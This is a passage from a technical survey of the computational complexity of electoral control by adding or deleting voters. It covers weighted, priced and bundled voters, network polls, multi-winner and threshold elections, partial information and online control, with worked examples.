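A voter of weight 5 counts as five identical ballots, which the chair can only add or delete together. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2015) gives examples such as shareholder meetings and Sweden's rural elections after 1866, in which the richest voters had up to 5,000 votes each. Weights also arise when people vote as a block. If each research group in a university department always votes together, a head of department who schedules a meeting during one group's main conference deletes a single voter whose weight is the size of that group.

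The budget still limits the number of voters, not their total weight, because calling a shareholder takes the same effort however many shares they own. In the weighted results below, p only has to tie for first.

Suppose a shareholder meeting uses 2-approval. Among those present, p has 10 points, a has 18, b has 15 and c has 9. The chair may add two of six absent shareholders, each of whom approves of p and one rival:

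| Rival approved | Weights of the absent shareholders |
|---|---|
| a | 9 and 4 |
| b | 6 and 3 |
| c | 5 and 2 |

If two shareholders have the same approvals, the heavier one helps p at least as much against every rival. The chair therefore only has to decide how many shareholders to add from each group with the same approvals, taking the heaviest first, which leaves ten plans to check. The only plan that works is to add the shareholders with weights 6 and 5, which leaves p and b tied on 21 points, with a on 18 and c on 14. The heaviest shareholder is no use because p has to gain eight points on a.

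If the number of candidates is fixed, so is the number of kinds of ballot, and the number of plans is polynomial. CCAV is therefore in P under k-approval, which in this setting includes plurality and veto. CCDV is also in P, because for each kind of ballot that doesn't approve p, the chair can delete the heaviest voters who cast it.

### When a heavier voter does more harm

This method fails under Borda. Suppose the only registered voter has weight 1 and ranks the candidates b, p, a. Two absent voters both rank them a, p, b, one with weight 1 and the other with weight 2. Adding the lighter voter leaves all three candidates tied on 2 points. Adding the heavier one instead gives 4 points to a, 3 to p and 2 to b, so candidate a wins.

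An election of this kind can encode Partition, the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 22. The registered voter has weight 11, four absent voters have the four numbers as their weights, and the chair may add any or all of them. If the added voters have total weight L, then b has 22 points, p has 11 + L and a has 2L. So p ties or beats b only if L is at least 11, and ties or beats a only if L is at most 11. The chair therefore has to find voters whose weights total exactly 11, such as 3 and 8.

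Faliszewski and colleagues extended this proof to show that weighted CCAV and CCDV are NP-complete under every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates and at least three different scores in its vector.

The Condorcet proof uses the same idea. One registered voter has weight 1 and the ranking p, a, b, and another has weight 22 and the ranking b, p, a. Four absent voters have weights 6, 10, 12 and 16 and the ranking a, p, b. If the chair adds absent voters with a total weight of exactly 22, p beats both rivals by 23 to 22. If the total is lower, b beats both rivals, and if it is higher, a does. There is a Condorcet winner in every case, so the proof applies to any rule that elects one whenever one exists, including Copeland, maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs. Weighted CCAV and CCDV are NP-hard under all these rules, even with three candidates.

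The integer program for three candidates treated voters with the same ranking as interchangeable, but they are not when their weights differ. Both proofs also depend on large weights, which fit in a short input because each weight is written in digits. If the weights are small, the chair can tabulate every combination of margins that a set of voters could produce, and with three candidates the table is small enough to search.

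Destructive control stays easy under every scoring rule with a fixed vector. For each rival, the chair calculates how many points the rival would gain on the targeted candidate if each voter were added or deleted, taking the voter's weight into account. The chair then adds or deletes the voters who produce the largest gains first.

Weights affect manipulators differently from the chair. Under Condorcet, weighted manipulators who want p to win can all rank p first, so their problem is in P. The chair has to work with the ballots that voters already have, and its problem is NP-complete. Under 2-approval with a fixed number of candidates, at least three, the chair's problem is in P and the manipulators' problem is NP-complete. Each manipulator has to give a second approval to some rival, and the group has to divide these approvals without helping any rival too much.

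### Weights and many candidates

When the number of candidates is not fixed, the chair can no longer try every combination of ballot types. For adding voters under 2-approval, Faliszewski and colleagues found a method that discards voters who cannot belong to any successful plan. In the shareholder example, p has to gain eight points on a, and no single absent shareholder can provide that many, so neither of the two added shareholders can approve of a. The chair discards the two who do, can discard no one else, and adds the two heaviest shareholders left, with weights 6 and 5.

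When voters have weights, constructive control by adding voters (CCAV) is in P for 1- and 2-approval and for 1-veto, and constructive control by deleting voters (CCDV) is in P for 1-approval and for 1- and 2-veto. Both problems are NP-complete for larger k, so each limit on k is one lower than without weights. They can be hard even when the weights are small. For example, CCAV under 3-approval is NP-hard when every weight is 1 or 3.

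In the hard cases, the chair can use a simple greedy method, going through p's absent supporters from heaviest to lightest and adding each one whose ballot leaves out at least one rival currently ahead of p. In the shareholder example, this adds the voters with weights 9, 6 and 5, one more voter than necessary. Under 3-approval, the method is guaranteed to add at most three times the minimum number of voters, however many candidates there are.

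To see why, for each rival, count the voters needed to bring p level with that rival, using the heaviest voters who leave that rival out. Let M be the largest of these counts. Every successful plan must add at least M voters. Suppose some rival z is still ahead after 3M additions.

1. The method never skips a voter who leaves out z while z is ahead. If M of the added voters had left out z, p would have caught up, so at least 2M + 1 of them approve of z.
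2. The method added the last of these because another rival, y, was still ahead. By the same argument, fewer than M of the earlier ones left out y, so at least M + 1 of them approve of both y and z.
3. Those ballots approve of p, y, z and nobody else. The method added the last of them because a third rival was still ahead, but the M before it had all left that rival out, which would have been enough for p to catch up. This is a contradiction.

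The same reasoning gives a ratio of 4 under 4-approval, and so on for larger k. The covering method used for approval voting also works with weights, and its ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For deleting voters under k-approval and adding them under k-veto, that ratio grows only with the logarithm of k, because each useful ballot affects at most k rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues stated in a 2013 conference version that the greedy method has no fixed ratio for these two problems. They corrected this in 2015 by proving a ratio of k.

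### Voters with different prices

Some voters cost more to add than others, since one may need transport to the polling station and another only a leaflet. Miąsko and Faliszewski (2015), in *The complexity of priced control in elections*, give each voter a price and the chair a fixed budget. Problems that were hard without prices remain hard, because they are the special case in which all prices are equal. Miąsko and Faliszewski also proved that the voter problems that were easy under plurality, approval and Condorcet remain easy.

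When voters have prices, the greedy methods choose the cheapest ones. In the plurality example, p has 40 first places, a has 45 and b has 43. The chair can make p the only winner by adding p's six cheapest absent supporters, or by deleting the six cheapest supporters of a and the four cheapest of b. All of p's supporters have the same effect on the scores, so only their prices matter.

When voters have prices, a chair who adds voters to stop candidate a from winning alone can't simply pick the closest rival. Suppose b needs two more votes to tie with a, and p needs five. If b's absent supporters cost 30 each and p's cost 10 each, the tie costs 60 with b and 50 with p. The chair therefore has to work out the cost for each rival and choose the cheapest.

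Prices also matter if the chair can both add and delete voters. Suppose adding a voter costs 15 and deleting one costs 10. Making p the only winner costs 90 by adding alone and 100 by deleting alone. But adding four of p's supporters and deleting two of a's supporters costs 80 and leaves p with 44 votes against 43 for each rival. The chair can find the cheapest mixture by trying each number of additions and working out which deletions are still needed.

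Under Borda, ballots differ in both price and effect, so sorting them may not find the cheapest plan. Suppose there are six candidates, and the chair wants a rival to gain six points on the leader. One absent voter would provide five points for a price of 6, and two others would provide three points each for a price of 4 each. The first voter offers the most points and the most points per unit of price, but any plan that includes that voter costs at least 10, while the other two together cost 8. The chair can find the cheapest plan with dynamic programming, which builds a table of answers to smaller problems. Here the table records the lowest price for each number of points gained, and the chair updates it one voter at a time.

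The table stays small if the rule's scores are small numbers. Miąsko and Faliszewski constructed a scoring rule under which destructive voter control is easy without prices but NP-hard with them. They left open whether this is true of any natural voting rule.

If voters had both weights and prices, the problem would be hard even in a two-candidate plurality election. The chair would need to find supporters of p with enough total weight at a low enough total price. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

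### Voters who bring others

A speech or a television advertisement may bring out many voters at once, including some of the other side's. In *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2014), Bulteau, Chen and colleagues model this by giving each absent voter a bundle, which contains that voter and everyone else who turns out if the chair persuades that voter. Only the people the chair persuades count toward the budget, and anyone in two chosen bundles still votes only once.

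Bundles make plurality at least as hard to control as approval voting. Suppose a household has four members, who support p, a, b and c, and persuading one of them to vote brings out all four. Each candidate then gains one vote, just as they would from a single approval ballot for all four. Households can therefore reproduce any approval election, including the one built from triples to prove that adding voters is hard.

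When bundles overlap, the problem is hard even with two candidates and three people per bundle. Suppose g leads p by two votes and the chair may persuade six people. Some absent people support g, and for every two of them who are friends, an absent supporter of p would bring both along. Persuading one such supporter gives p one vote and g two. Persuading six gives p six votes, so p closes the gap only if the six bring at most four of g's supporters in total. Four people form only six pairs, so the chair must find four supporters of g who are all friends with one another.

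With larger numbers, the chair has to find a large group of mutual friends, which is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size of the group. The problem is therefore hard even for small budgets. Bulteau and colleagues proved this for CCAV with bundles of three, and *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* extended it to all four problems with two candidates. The latter also examined simpler kinds of bundle under plurality. In the table, "mutual" means that if one person brings another, the reverse is also true:

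| Bundles | CCAV | CCDV | DCAV | DCDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual, at most two people | P | P | P | P |
| Mutual, at most three people | NP-hard | NP-hard | P | P |
| Separate households of any size | NP-hard | NP-hard | P | P |
| Mutual, any size, even with two candidates | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When mutual bundles contain at most three people, each person has at most two friends, so the friendships form rows and rings. Suppose five absent voters, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row and support d, c, d, d and c. Each voter who is persuaded to vote also brings their immediate neighbours. If a chair who wants d to overtake c persuades voters 2 and 3, voters 1 to 4 turn out and d gains two votes on c. Persuading voters 3 and 4 instead brings out voters 2 to 5, who give each candidate two votes, so d gains nothing on c.

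Dynamic programming finds the best choice by working out how much d can gain for each stretch of the row and each number of people persuaded. This solves the destructive problems because the chair can consider one rival at a time and ignore everyone else's votes. A chair who wants p to win must track all the rivals at once, and with many candidates the constructive problems are NP-hard.

In the table's last row, the destructive problems are hard too. For CCDV, suppose everyone supports g and nobody supports p. Then p can tie only if no votes are left, so the chair has to solve the Dominating Set problem, which is to find a few people whose friends include everyone else.

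Even when the chair can persuade any number of people, deciding whether any plan works in CCAV is NP-hard. This rules out approximation unless P equals NP, for the same reason as under Condorcet. The problem remains hard with single-peaked preferences, but Bulteau and colleagues found that it can be solved in polynomial time with single-crossing preferences. It is also easier when an advertisement brings out everyone with certain preferences. The number of different bundles then depends only on the number of candidates, and all four problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

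### Polls that spread through a network

On a social network, someone may see a poll only after a friend has voted in it. De, Dey and Sanyal (2024), in *Voter Participation Control in Online Polls*, study a chair who pays people not to vote, so that candidate p is the only winner under plurality. Each person has a price. The person who starts the poll always votes, and everyone else votes if a friend has voted, unless the chair has paid them not to.

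Suppose the person who starts a poll supports p and has two friends. The first friend supports p and would pass the poll on to five supporters of g. The second supports g and would pass it on to three supporters of p. If everyone takes part, g wins by six votes to five. A chair who wants p to win and can pay one person not to take part should pay the first friend, even though that friend supports p. The five supporters of g then never see the poll, and p wins by four votes to one. In an ordinary plurality election, by contrast, deleting one of p's own supporters never helps p.

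De and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates and unlimited money. With more candidates, it is NP-complete even if the network is a tree, with only one route between any two people.

The triples abc, cde, def, fgh and ghi show how the problem can be hard on a tree. Suppose the poll first passes along a chain containing five supporters of each element from a to i. The last person in the chain has four friends who support p, and also passes the poll to five branches, one for each triple. Each branch is a row of six people. The first two support z, the next three each support a different element of the triple, and the last supports p. The chair can get that last vote for p only by letting the other five vote too.

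If the chair keeps three branches, p has seven votes, z has six, and each element has five votes plus one for each kept branch that contains it. So p wins only if the three triples share no elements. If the chair keeps two branches, p has six votes and ties with the elements in them. With four branches, p and z tie on eight votes, and with five, z wins. Money does not help the chair, because the hard part is choosing which branches to keep.

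The problem is easy to solve when the network is a tree and there are few candidates. The chair starts with the people furthest from the person who started the poll and works inwards. For each person, the chair makes a table of the lowest cost of producing each possible combination of votes from that person and everyone who receives the poll through them. To build this table from the tables of the person's friends further out, the chair considers both paying each friend to stay out and using that friend's table.

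A chair who only wants some rival to finish ahead of candidate c can use a much smaller table, which records the difference between that rival's votes and c's. With 100 voters, there are 201 possible differences, while five candidates' vote counts could form nearly 97 million combinations. This destructive method is therefore fast on trees with any number of candidates. De and colleagues define destructive success as an outright win for someone other than c, but their algorithm checks only whether a rival can get more votes than c, so it also counts cases where two rivals tie ahead of c.

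Both methods extend to networks with low treewidth, a number that measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1. For a network of n people with treewidth w, the exponent of n in the running time grows with w for destructive control, and with w times the number of candidates for constructive control. A network that includes ten people who are all friends with one another has treewidth at least 9, so the methods are unlikely to be practical on social networks with many close-knit groups.

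### Adding and deleting together

A chair who can both add and delete voters may have a separate limit for each or one limit for the total. Faliszewski and colleagues, who call such combinations multimode control, showed that a fast method for separate limits can also be used for a shared limit. If the chair may make ten changes in all, they can run the method for each of the 11 ways to divide those changes between additions and deletions.

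If either action is hard to plan alone, combining them is hard too, because the limit on the other action may be zero. Two actions that are easy to plan separately are usually easy to plan together. Under plurality, for example, a chair with separate limits on adding and deleting voters can add as many supporters of the preferred candidate p as allowed, then repeatedly delete a supporter of the strongest remaining rival. Combining the actions to stop a candidate from winning is also easy to plan under Condorcet and approval voting.

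One exception is Ramon Llull's original system, in which the voters chose a winner from among themselves, so the lists of voters and candidates had to match. A chair who can add only voters, or only candidates, has at most one way to make the lists match and can check it quickly. If the chair can add both, there are many ways to match the lists, and choosing among them is as hard as adding voters under Llull's version of Copeland.

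Replacing voters one for one requires equal numbers of additions and deletions, and it may be harder to notice because turnout does not change. In the plurality example, where p has 40 first places and its rivals have 45 and 43, three replacements are not enough to make p the only winner. They would raise p to 43, but bringing both rivals down to 42 would take four deletions. Four replacements are enough if at least four of p's supporters are available to add. If there are fewer, the chair has to fill the remaining places with other candidates' supporters. A proof that adding or deleting voters is hard does not automatically apply to replacing them, because the limit on additions cannot be zero unless the limit on deletions is too, and vice versa.

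## What happens when an election fills several seats?

When an election fills one post, the chair either gets the result it wants or doesn't, but an election for a council or parliament has many possible results, and the chair may prefer some to others. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008), in *A Broader Picture of the Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, list aims of increasing generality: to seat one candidate, to seat a whole group, to seat as many members of a group as possible, or to get a committee with a high enough total value to the chair. Meir, Procaccia and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, also consider a chair who wants to keep a particular candidate from winning a seat.

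The total-value aim includes all the others. The chair gives each candidate a value, and a plan succeeds if the winners' values add up to at least a target. To seat p, the chair gives p the value 1, everyone else 0, and sets the target at 1. To seat a group of three, the chair gives each member 1, everyone else 0, and sets the target at 3. To keep z out, the chair gives z the value −1, everyone else 0, and sets the target at 0. Because the values are added up, the chair cannot use them to express a wish such as "either of these two, but not both". Ties for the last seat go to the candidate the chair values less.

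Meir and colleagues studied four rules under which the candidates with the most points take the seats:

| Rule | Each voter gives | Adding or deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| Single nontransferable vote | One point to one candidate | P for every aim |
| Bloc voting | One point each to as many candidates as there are seats | NP-complete, even to seat or exclude one candidate |
| Approval | One point each to any number of candidates | NP-complete, even to seat or exclude one candidate |
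| Cumulative voting | A fixed number of points, divided as the voter likes | NP-complete, even to seat or exclude one candidate |

### Filling seats like a knapsack

The single nontransferable vote is plurality with several seats. Suppose there are three seats, the chair may add nine voters, and each candidate has at least nine supporters who stayed at home:

| Candidate | a | b | c | d | e | f |
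|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 20 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Value to the chair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Without any additions, candidates a, b and c win, and the committee is worth 1. Eight more votes for f, the chair's favorite, would put f ahead of c and make the committee worth 6. Adding four voters for d and five for e is better for the chair. Both then have 11 votes and finish ahead of b, and the committee of a, d and e is worth 7.

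The algorithm tries each number of current leaders to keep. If the chair keeps only a, the two newcomers must each get more votes than b, so each needs 11. Choosing the newcomers is then a knapsack problem, in which each candidate has a value and a weight equal to the number of votes they still need. The chair can choose at most two candidates, with a total weight of at most nine. Knapsack is hard only when the weights can be huge. Here each unit of weight is an absent voter listed separately in the input, so a table of the best total value for every number of voters and seats is small enough to compute.

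Reversing the election reduces the problem of deleting voters to the problem of adding them. The example has 54 voters, so in the reversed election each candidate gets 54 points minus their number of votes. The three candidates with the most points are d, e and f, the losers of the real election. Deleting one of b's voters in the real election has the same effect as adding a voter for b in the reversed one. The chair reverses the sign of every value and uses the algorithm for adding voters to choose the best set of losers.

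### Why it is hard to keep someone out of a large committee

The problem is at least as hard under cumulative voting as under single-winner approval voting, because a voter can imitate an approval ballot by giving one point to each approved candidate and spreading the rest over dummy candidates.

Bloc voting with one seat is plurality, which is easy to control, so Meir and colleagues' proof uses many seats. For example, it turns an approval election with ten candidates and one seat into a bloc election with 11 seats by adding ten candidates who are certain to win, which leaves only one seat in doubt. A voter who approves of four of the original candidates gives the other seven of their 11 points to certain winners. Any points left over go to a large group of candidates who are certain to lose.

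Under approval voting, keeping a candidate out is easy when there is one seat, because only one rival has to catch up. With more seats, more rivals have to finish ahead. Suppose ten candidates, z and a to i, compete for nine seats, and nobody has voted yet. Five absent voters each approve of a different triple: abc, cde, def, fgh and ghi. The chair may add three of these voters and wants to keep z out. Only one candidate misses a seat, so all nine others must finish ahead of z, and the three added voters must together approve of all nine. Only the voters for abc, def and ghi do. With three seats instead of nine, adding any one of the five voters would be enough.

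This is the constructive problem in reverse. If each voter instead approves of only the candidates they previously left out, the order of finish is reversed, and making p win a one-seat election becomes keeping p off a committee that seats all but one candidate. The hardness therefore depends on the number of seats. With three seats and 20 rivals, the chair could check all 1,140 trios of rivals. For each trio, voters fall into only 16 types, depending on whether they approve of z and of each member of the trio, so a small integer program finds the best plan.

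### Rules that weigh approvals differently

Taking the candidates with the most approvals can give every seat to one faction, so researchers have proposed other ways to turn approval ballots into a committee. Yang (2023), in *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, studied six rules. The last column shows the result if the seven-member society fills two seats with the approval ballots from the start of the report:

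| Rule | Winning committee | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (AV) | The candidates with the most approvals | c with b or d |
| Satisfaction approval (SAV) | The most points, when each voter splits one point equally among the candidates they approve of | b, c |
| Net satisfaction approval (NSAV) | As SAV, but each voter also takes away one point, split equally among the other candidates | b, c |
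| Proportional approval (PAV) | The highest score, when a voter adds 1 for the first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on | b, c |
| Chamberlin–Courant (ABCCV) | The most voters with at least one approved member | b, c |
| Minimax approval (MAV) | The smallest distance from the unhappiest voter, counting candidates on the ballot or the committee but not both | Any pair except a, b |

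If the chair adds the two absent members, who approve of a, c and d, then c and d win under approval voting. Under proportional approval voting, b and c still win, by 9 points to 8.5, because a voter who approves of both c and d adds only half a point for d when c is also on the committee.

In Yang's version of control, the chair succeeds only if every winning committee includes all of its chosen candidates, so success doesn't depend on how ties are broken. Control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both NP-hard under the first five rules, even with one seat. With one seat, proportional approval and Chamberlin–Courant are the same as approval voting. Under satisfaction approval, a voter who approves of p and three rivals gives each a quarter of a point, so the proof for adding voters needs only new starting scores.

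Minimax approval is different. With one seat, the winners are the candidates who appear on all of the longest ballots, or everyone if no candidate does. Suppose one registered voter approves of p and the nine elements. For each triple, an absent voter approves of p, the six elements outside the triple and three dummy candidates who appear on no other ballot. Every ballot has ten names, so they all count as longest. For p to be the only winner, every element must be missing from some added ballot, so a chair who may add three voters again has to find abc, def and ghi.

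Under minimax approval, the chair can solve the problem of deleting voters in polynomial time for any fixed number of seats. It tries every committee that contains its group with every possible limit on the distance between a voter and the committee. Each time, it deletes exactly the voters beyond the limit, because deleting anyone else could only help committees without the full group. It then checks that it has not deleted more voters than allowed and that each of those other committees still has a voter beyond the limit. Yang believed minimax was the first natural rule for which adding and deleting voters differ in complexity, but Lin's 2010 results for 3-approval and 3-veto had already shown such differences.

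With many seats, the chair may be unable to tell whether it needs to act. Suppose everyone in a network has exactly three friends. Each person is a candidate, each friendship is a voter who approves of the two friends, and three more voters approve only of p. Under Chamberlin–Courant, if the committee can be filled with people who are all strangers to one another, it satisfies three voters per seat, the most possible, without including p. If it can't, any committee without p includes two friends who share a voter, and replacing one of them with p satisfies more voters. So p is sure of a seat exactly when no large enough group of strangers exists, which is coNP-hard to decide. The same construction works for proportional approval, and Yang proved with a different proof that the question is NP-hard under minimax. It is not known whether adding or deleting voters under these rules belongs to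 a still harder class.

Under all six rules, the problems are easier to solve when there are few candidates. Five candidates, for example, allow only 32 different approval ballots. If there are two seats, four committees contain p, so 15 possible sets of winning committees would satisfy a chair who wants to seat p. For each set, an integer program checks whether the chair can make exactly those committees win. All the problems are therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. They are also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters. Having few seats does not make the problems easier in general, because most of them are hard even with one seat. For deletion under minimax, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of seats, and nobody knows whether this is avoidable.

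### Coalitions and the entry threshold

In many parliaments, parties receive seats in proportion to their votes and no party governs alone. A chair may then care less about one party than about the coalition it will join. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, model an election in which each voter votes for one party. A party whose share of all votes cast is below an entry threshold gets no seats, and its votes drop out of the count. The chair can have two objectives:

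- **Joint objective:** the coalition's parties together receive at least a target share of the votes that count.
- **Favoured-party objective:** one party receives at least a target share of the coalition's votes, which would strengthen its hand inside the government.

The chair may pursue the first goal alone or both together. As in single-winner elections with priced voters, each voter has their own price, and the chair's total spending must stay within a budget.

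Suppose 1,000 people vote and the threshold is 5%. The coalition consists of the favoured party, p, with 300 votes, and q, with 175. The opposition consists of r, with 473, and a minor party, s, with 52. The coalition has 47.5% of the votes, and the chair wants it to have half. Removing a supporter of s costs 100, perhaps because they are unusually committed, while adding or removing anyone else costs 10.

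| Cheapest plan of each kind | Voters | Cost | Coalition's share of votes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove supporters of s | 3 | 300 | 475 of 948, or 50.1% |
| Add supporters of p or q | 41 | 410 | 516 of 989, or 52.2% |
| Remove supporters of r | 50 | 500 | 475 of 950, or 50.0% |

With three fewer supporters, s has 49 of 997 votes, just under 5%, so all 49 are excluded from the count. This is the cheapest plan even though each of these voters costs ten times as much to delete as any other.

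Adding 41 voters can also push s below the threshold, because with 1,041 votes cast, s needs 53 votes and has only 52. The new voters don't have to support the coalition. They can support a fringe party that stays below the threshold, since their votes raise the number s needs and are then excluded from the count. The second objective can restrict which voters to add. If p must have at least 60% of the coalition's votes and all 41 new voters support the coalition, at least ten of them must vote for p.

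Barr and colleagues use vote shares as a stand-in for seats, which is less reliable when the result is close. In a parliament of 100 seats, the widely used D'Hondt method would turn the 50.1% in the first plan into 50 seats, one short of a majority.

Barr and colleagues prove that adding and deleting voters are both in P, for either objective and any threshold. They extend a method that Put and Faliszewski developed in 2016 for a chair with one favourite party. The number of votes a party needs to meet the threshold depends on turnout, so the chair first fixes the total number of voters to add. It then goes through the parties one by one, adding each party's cheapest supporters first. A table records the lowest cost of reaching each combination of counted votes for the favoured party, its partners and the opposition. For deletion, the chair starts with an empty electorate and chooses whom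 to keep.

The formula in the paper's appendix needs a correction. It allows only two options for each party, which either reaches the threshold or receives no added voters and has none of its votes counted. This leaves out the fringe-party plan and allows the chair to ignore an opposition party that has already passed the threshold. In the deletion version, the formula would have the chair remove all 52 supporters of s instead of three. Calculating each party's counted votes from its final total fixes these errors, and the method still takes polynomial time.

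That running time grows with about the fifth power of the number of voters, so the algorithm is far too slow for a national electorate. But with ten parties, there are only 1,024 combinations of parties passing or missing the threshold, and an integer program could find the fewest voters to add or delete for each.

The threshold makes computation harder for a briber, who pays voters to move parties up their rankings at a price per swap, than for a chair who adds or deletes voters. Barr and colleagues show that the bribery problem is in P without a threshold and NP-hard with one. The briber has to give parties enough voters to enter parliament, but can move each voter cheaply to only a few parties, and these constraints are enough to encode the exact-cover problem. The chair knows which party each ballot supports, so the chair only has to decide how many supporters each party should have.

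## What if the chair does not know the votes, or must decide as voters arrive?

So far, the chair has known the voting rule and every ballot before acting. A real campaign may know only an absent voter's favourite candidate, or may have to decide whether to put effort into one household before knowing who lives in the next. Missing information makes some of the easy problems hard and leaves others easy.

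### Ballots the chair knows only in part

*Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* (Reger, 2016) studies a chair who knows the ballots only in part and wants a plan that lets p win or tie however the missing parts turn out. The missing parts may be in the ballots of registered voters, unregistered voters, or both.

Gaps in the registered voters' ballots never make the problem of adding voters harder to compute. The chair works out the largest lead each rival could have over p and uses these leads as the starting scores. The ballots the chair can add are complete, so the usual methods still work.

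Missing information about the unregistered voters' ballots can make the problem hard, even under 2-approval. Suppose five unregistered voters all rank p first, and the chair knows only that each one's second choice is in the voter's triple: abc, cde, def, fgh or ghi. The plan has to work whichever member of the triple gets the second approval, so the chair must treat the ballot as if it supported all three. Suppose p starts two points behind each of the nine elements, and the chair may add three voters. Adding three puts p one point ahead of where the elements started, so an element in two of the chosen triples could gain two points and beat p. With fewer additions, some element could still finish ahead. The chair must therefore find three triples that cover each element exactly once, which is the same exact-cover puzzle as under 4-approval.

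Under plurality, adding voters stays easy because the chair adds only voters certain to rank p first, and the rest of their ballots doesn't matter. Deleting voters becomes hard. Suppose five registered voters each have a triple of candidates, any of whom they might rank first, and each of the nine candidates in these triples could finish one vote ahead of p. Deleting one of these voters removes a possible vote from three candidates at once, so a chair who may delete three voters has to find three whose triples cover all nine candidates.

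The table gives Reger's results for the k-approval problems that are easy with complete ballots but can become hard with incomplete ones. In the two columns for adding voters, the unregistered voters' ballots are incomplete.

| What the chair knows about an incomplete ballot | Adding, 2-approval | Adding, 3-approval | Deleting, plurality or 2-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some head-to-head preferences | NPC | NPC | NPC |
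| The exact places of some candidates | NPC | NPC | NPC |
| Everything except the order within one or more blocks | NPC | NPC | NPC |
| The order of some candidates, who may differ between voters | P | NPC | NPC |
| The order at the bottom | P | P | NPC |
| The order at the top | P | P | P |
| Everything or nothing | P | P | P |
| The order of some candidates, the same ones for every voter | P | P | P |

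Under k-veto, every problem that is easy with complete ballots stays easy with incomplete ones. The chair ignores a veto that might go to any of three rivals, because it is not certain to hurt any of them, so an incomplete ballot never involves more rivals than a complete one. By contrast, the chair must count an approval that might go to any of three rivals as a possible gain for all three.

Erdélyi and Reger (2017), in *Possible Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information*, asked instead whether a plan works for at least one way of filling the gaps. Such a plan could succeed but is not guaranteed to. Here, gaps in the registered voters' ballots make the problem harder than gaps in the unregistered voters' ballots do. Under 2-approval, when the chair knows only some head-to-head preferences, adding voters is NP-complete if the registered voters' ballots are incomplete,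 but in P if only the unregistered voters' ballots are. The first problem is hard even when the chair can add no voters, because deciding whether the registered ballots could be completed so that p wins is already NP-complete. In the second, the chair adds only voters who might approve of p, so one of each added voter's two approvals can go to p and only the other remains to be assigned.

Stopping a candidate is easy under every scoring rule in this optimistic version. The chair picks a rival, fills in each ballot to help that rival as much as possible against the targeted candidate, and then sorts the voters as usual.

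### A voting rule that nobody has announced

Some computer science departments ask their members to rank job applicants without telling them how the rankings will be counted. *Bribery and Voter Control under Voting-Rule Uncertainty* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) uses this example to motivate a model in which the chair knows every ballot but not which of several rules will apply. For CCAV, the chair needs one set of added voters that makes p win or tie under every one of those rules.

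Suppose the rule will be either plurality or veto. Only first and last places matter, and the chair never adds a voter who ranks p last. The chair tries every combination of the number of added voters who rank p first and the number who rank p in the middle. Each combination fixes p's final scores under both rules, which sets the maximum number of first places each rival may gain and the minimum number of last places each must gain.

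For example, suppose the chair adds three voters, exactly one of whom ranks p first:

| Candidate | First places now | Last places now | First places it may gain | Last places it must gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 8 | – | – |
| a | 11 | 7 | 0 | at least 1 |
| b | 9 | 6 | at most 2 | at least 2 |
| c | 5 | 14 | at most 6 | 0 |

Each absent voter is a pipe from the candidate they rank first to the candidate they rank last. The chair can meet all the requirements by adding one voter with p first and b last, one with b first and a last, and one with c first and b last. Adding a voter with a first and b last would not help, because a would overtake p under plurality. Finding suitable voters is again a flow problem, and there are few enough pairs of numbers to try them all, so CCAV for this pair of rules is in P.

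Replacing plurality with 2-approval makes the problem NP-complete, although CCAV is easy under 2-approval or veto alone. A voter can now single out three rivals, approving of two and vetoing one. In the proof, each absent voter represents a permitted combination of a teacher, a class and a room, and ranks the teacher first, the class second and the room last. With k rooms, the chair may add k voters. For p to win, every room must get one more veto, and no teacher or class can gain two approvals, so the chair has to solve the three-dimensional matching puzzle.

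Erdélyi and colleagues classified the complexity of CCAV for almost every list of two or more k-approval and k-veto rules. It is in P for plurality with 2-approval, plurality with veto, and veto with 2-veto. They proved it NP-complete for all other lists except those that combine 3-approval with plurality, with 2-approval, or with both, which they left open.

Uncertainty can also make the chair's problem easier. CCAV is NP-complete under Bucklin, but it is in P if the rule might be either Bucklin or simple majority, which elects only a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Any such candidate also wins under Bucklin, so the chair only has to solve the easy majority problem.

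### Deciding at the door

*The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) illustrates adding voters with a candidate who walks through her district in a fixed order. At each door she learns how the voter would vote and, if the voter is unregistered, decides whether to persuade them to register, which she can do only a limited number of times. She knows who lives in the remaining houses and which of them are registered, but not whom they support. For deleting voters, the example is a dean who collects paper ballots around a table and can pocket a few.

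In online control, the chair must decide about each voter as that voter arrives. The input consists of the votes and decisions so far, the current voter's ballot, the order of the remaining voters, the remaining budget and the chair's list of acceptable winners. The problem is to determine whether the chair can make a decision about the current voter that guarantees an acceptable winner however later voters vote, provided the chair also decides well about them.

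In the ordinary problems, the chair needs one set of voters that works. When voters arrive one at a time, each decision must leave the chair able to succeed whatever the remaining ballots are. A list of voters is no longer enough to show that the chair can succeed, because each decision may depend on the ballots so far. A complete strategy could need a separate entry for every possible sequence of ballots.

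A computer can still answer the question without much memory by following one sequence of decisions and ballots to the end, recording whether the chair succeeded, and reusing the same memory for the next sequence. For every rule whose winners are quick to compute, online control is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

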